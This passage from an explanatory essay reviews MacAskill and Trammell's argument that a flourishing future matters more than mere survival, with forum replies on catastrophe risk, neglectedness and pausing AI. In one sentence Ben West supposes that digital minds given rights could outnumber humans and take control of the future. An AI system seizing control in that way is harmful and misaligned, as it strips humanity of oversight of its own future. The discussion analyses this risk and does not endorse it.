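Another of their arguments concerns which worlds get saved. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95 per cent likely to be badly run (0.38/0.40). Its expected flourishing is therefore 1.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if both kinds of world were still equally likely.

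Combined with Riché's R, this argument implies that preventing a catastrophe can reduce long-term value. If the catastrophe would have been extinction, and other civilisations would then have created 75 per cent of the average value, or 7.5 points, the rescue loses 5.6 points. These numbers are invented, and real catastrophes are partly bad luck that could strike a well-run world. But if either argument holds in a strong form, the other is riskier to rely on.

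MacAskill and Trammell estimate that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Even the least favourable combination of these estimates favours flourishing by a factor of 10. They claim only that the two are roughly comparable, because they trust the tractability estimate least. Governing distant space, for example, would probably require international rules, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment. Work in a new field might also come too late if superintelligence is close. But they recall that a decade earlier they were also very sceptical about work on AI takeover.

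### The replies

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) introduced the series on the forum, where the most detailed objection was to MacAskill's estimate of the chance of survival. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argued that the people who have studied the problem longest almost all put the chance of disaster far above 10 per cent. Another commenter, Arepo, replied that people who reject the arguments for disaster have little reason to stay in the field and say so, which would bias the sample.

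MacAskill had already conceded that his argument fails for somebody who thinks catastrophe very likely, though this requires a lot of pessimism. If flourishing is at 10 per cent and the chance of survival is 50 per cent, flourishing still has nine times the scale of survival. The two are equal only if the chance of survival is also 10 per cent. Herd's argument therefore needs a risk of catastrophe much higher than 10 per cent, or a more optimistic view of what survivors would achieve.

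Rohin Shah questioned whether survival is less neglected. MacAskill had argued that most people badly want not to die, so a high risk would require a major failure of rationality. Shah thought such failures were normal for anything that needs foresight, and pointed out that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing. MacAskill replied that people treat the risk of dying within ten years differently, and will almost never knowingly accept a 5 per cent chance of it. David Mathers noted that a disaster doesn't require everyone to be irrational. One overconfident laboratory might be enough, and holding back achieves little if a rival goes ahead.

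JackM argued that survival is good only if the future is good, whereas promoting flourishing is robustly good. Ben West argued that promoting flourishing is not robustly good in practice. For example, giving rights to digital minds might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber humans and take control of the future. He thought preventing extinction was one of the most robust interventions available. MacAskill agreed that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might not be robust.

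This exchange also bears on Riché's break-even points, which assume that we can tell whether a project will help or harm. If half of the effort meant to improve alignment did as much harm as the other half did good, the average benefit would be zero, and multiplying tractability by any amount would leave it at zero.

In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) credited the series with a dramatic change of mind about the best thing to do, and had since joined Forethought. The forum devoted a week to the essays in April 2026. Tremlett (2026) announced it in *Better Futures Highlight Week* and invited readers to question Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays.

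In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader asked whether funders should radically cut spending on biological and nuclear risks. The series does not commit its authors to such cuts, since they recommend a mixed portfolio and expect personal aptitude to decide most careers. Moorhouse said that longtermism rarely decides his own priorities among the subjects Forethought studies, because those subjects could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

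Participants in the thread also disagreed about pausing AI development. One wanted an immediate pause, to allow time to improve the values and philosophical competence of the first human-level systems. Another replied that an international pause two years later might do ten times as much good, because AI could by then help with the work. By Ord's estimate, a two-year delay would put about six of some 20 billion galaxies out of reach. Any effect on survival or alignment would matter far more, and a pause might well affect both.

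### Reasons closer to home

The models in this section count only the long-term future. MacAskill says this leaves out obvious reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as not wanting yourself and everyone you love to die. Forethought acknowledges that special obligations to people alive today also generally favour work on survival.

These reasons are strong even by ordinary standards. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. On that basis, Forethought calculates that Americans alone should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. This estimate excludes the value of future generations and of resources in space.

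These reasons apply more to some kinds of extinction than to others. A voter in the *Discussion Thread* who sees no value in creating happy people for their own sake still thought preventing all-out nuclear war was great, but wouldn't have considered humanity's slow disappearance through people having fewer children a great moral catastrophe. Someone with impartial, total values and a low R would see nearly the same loss in both cases, because the galaxies would stay empty either way.
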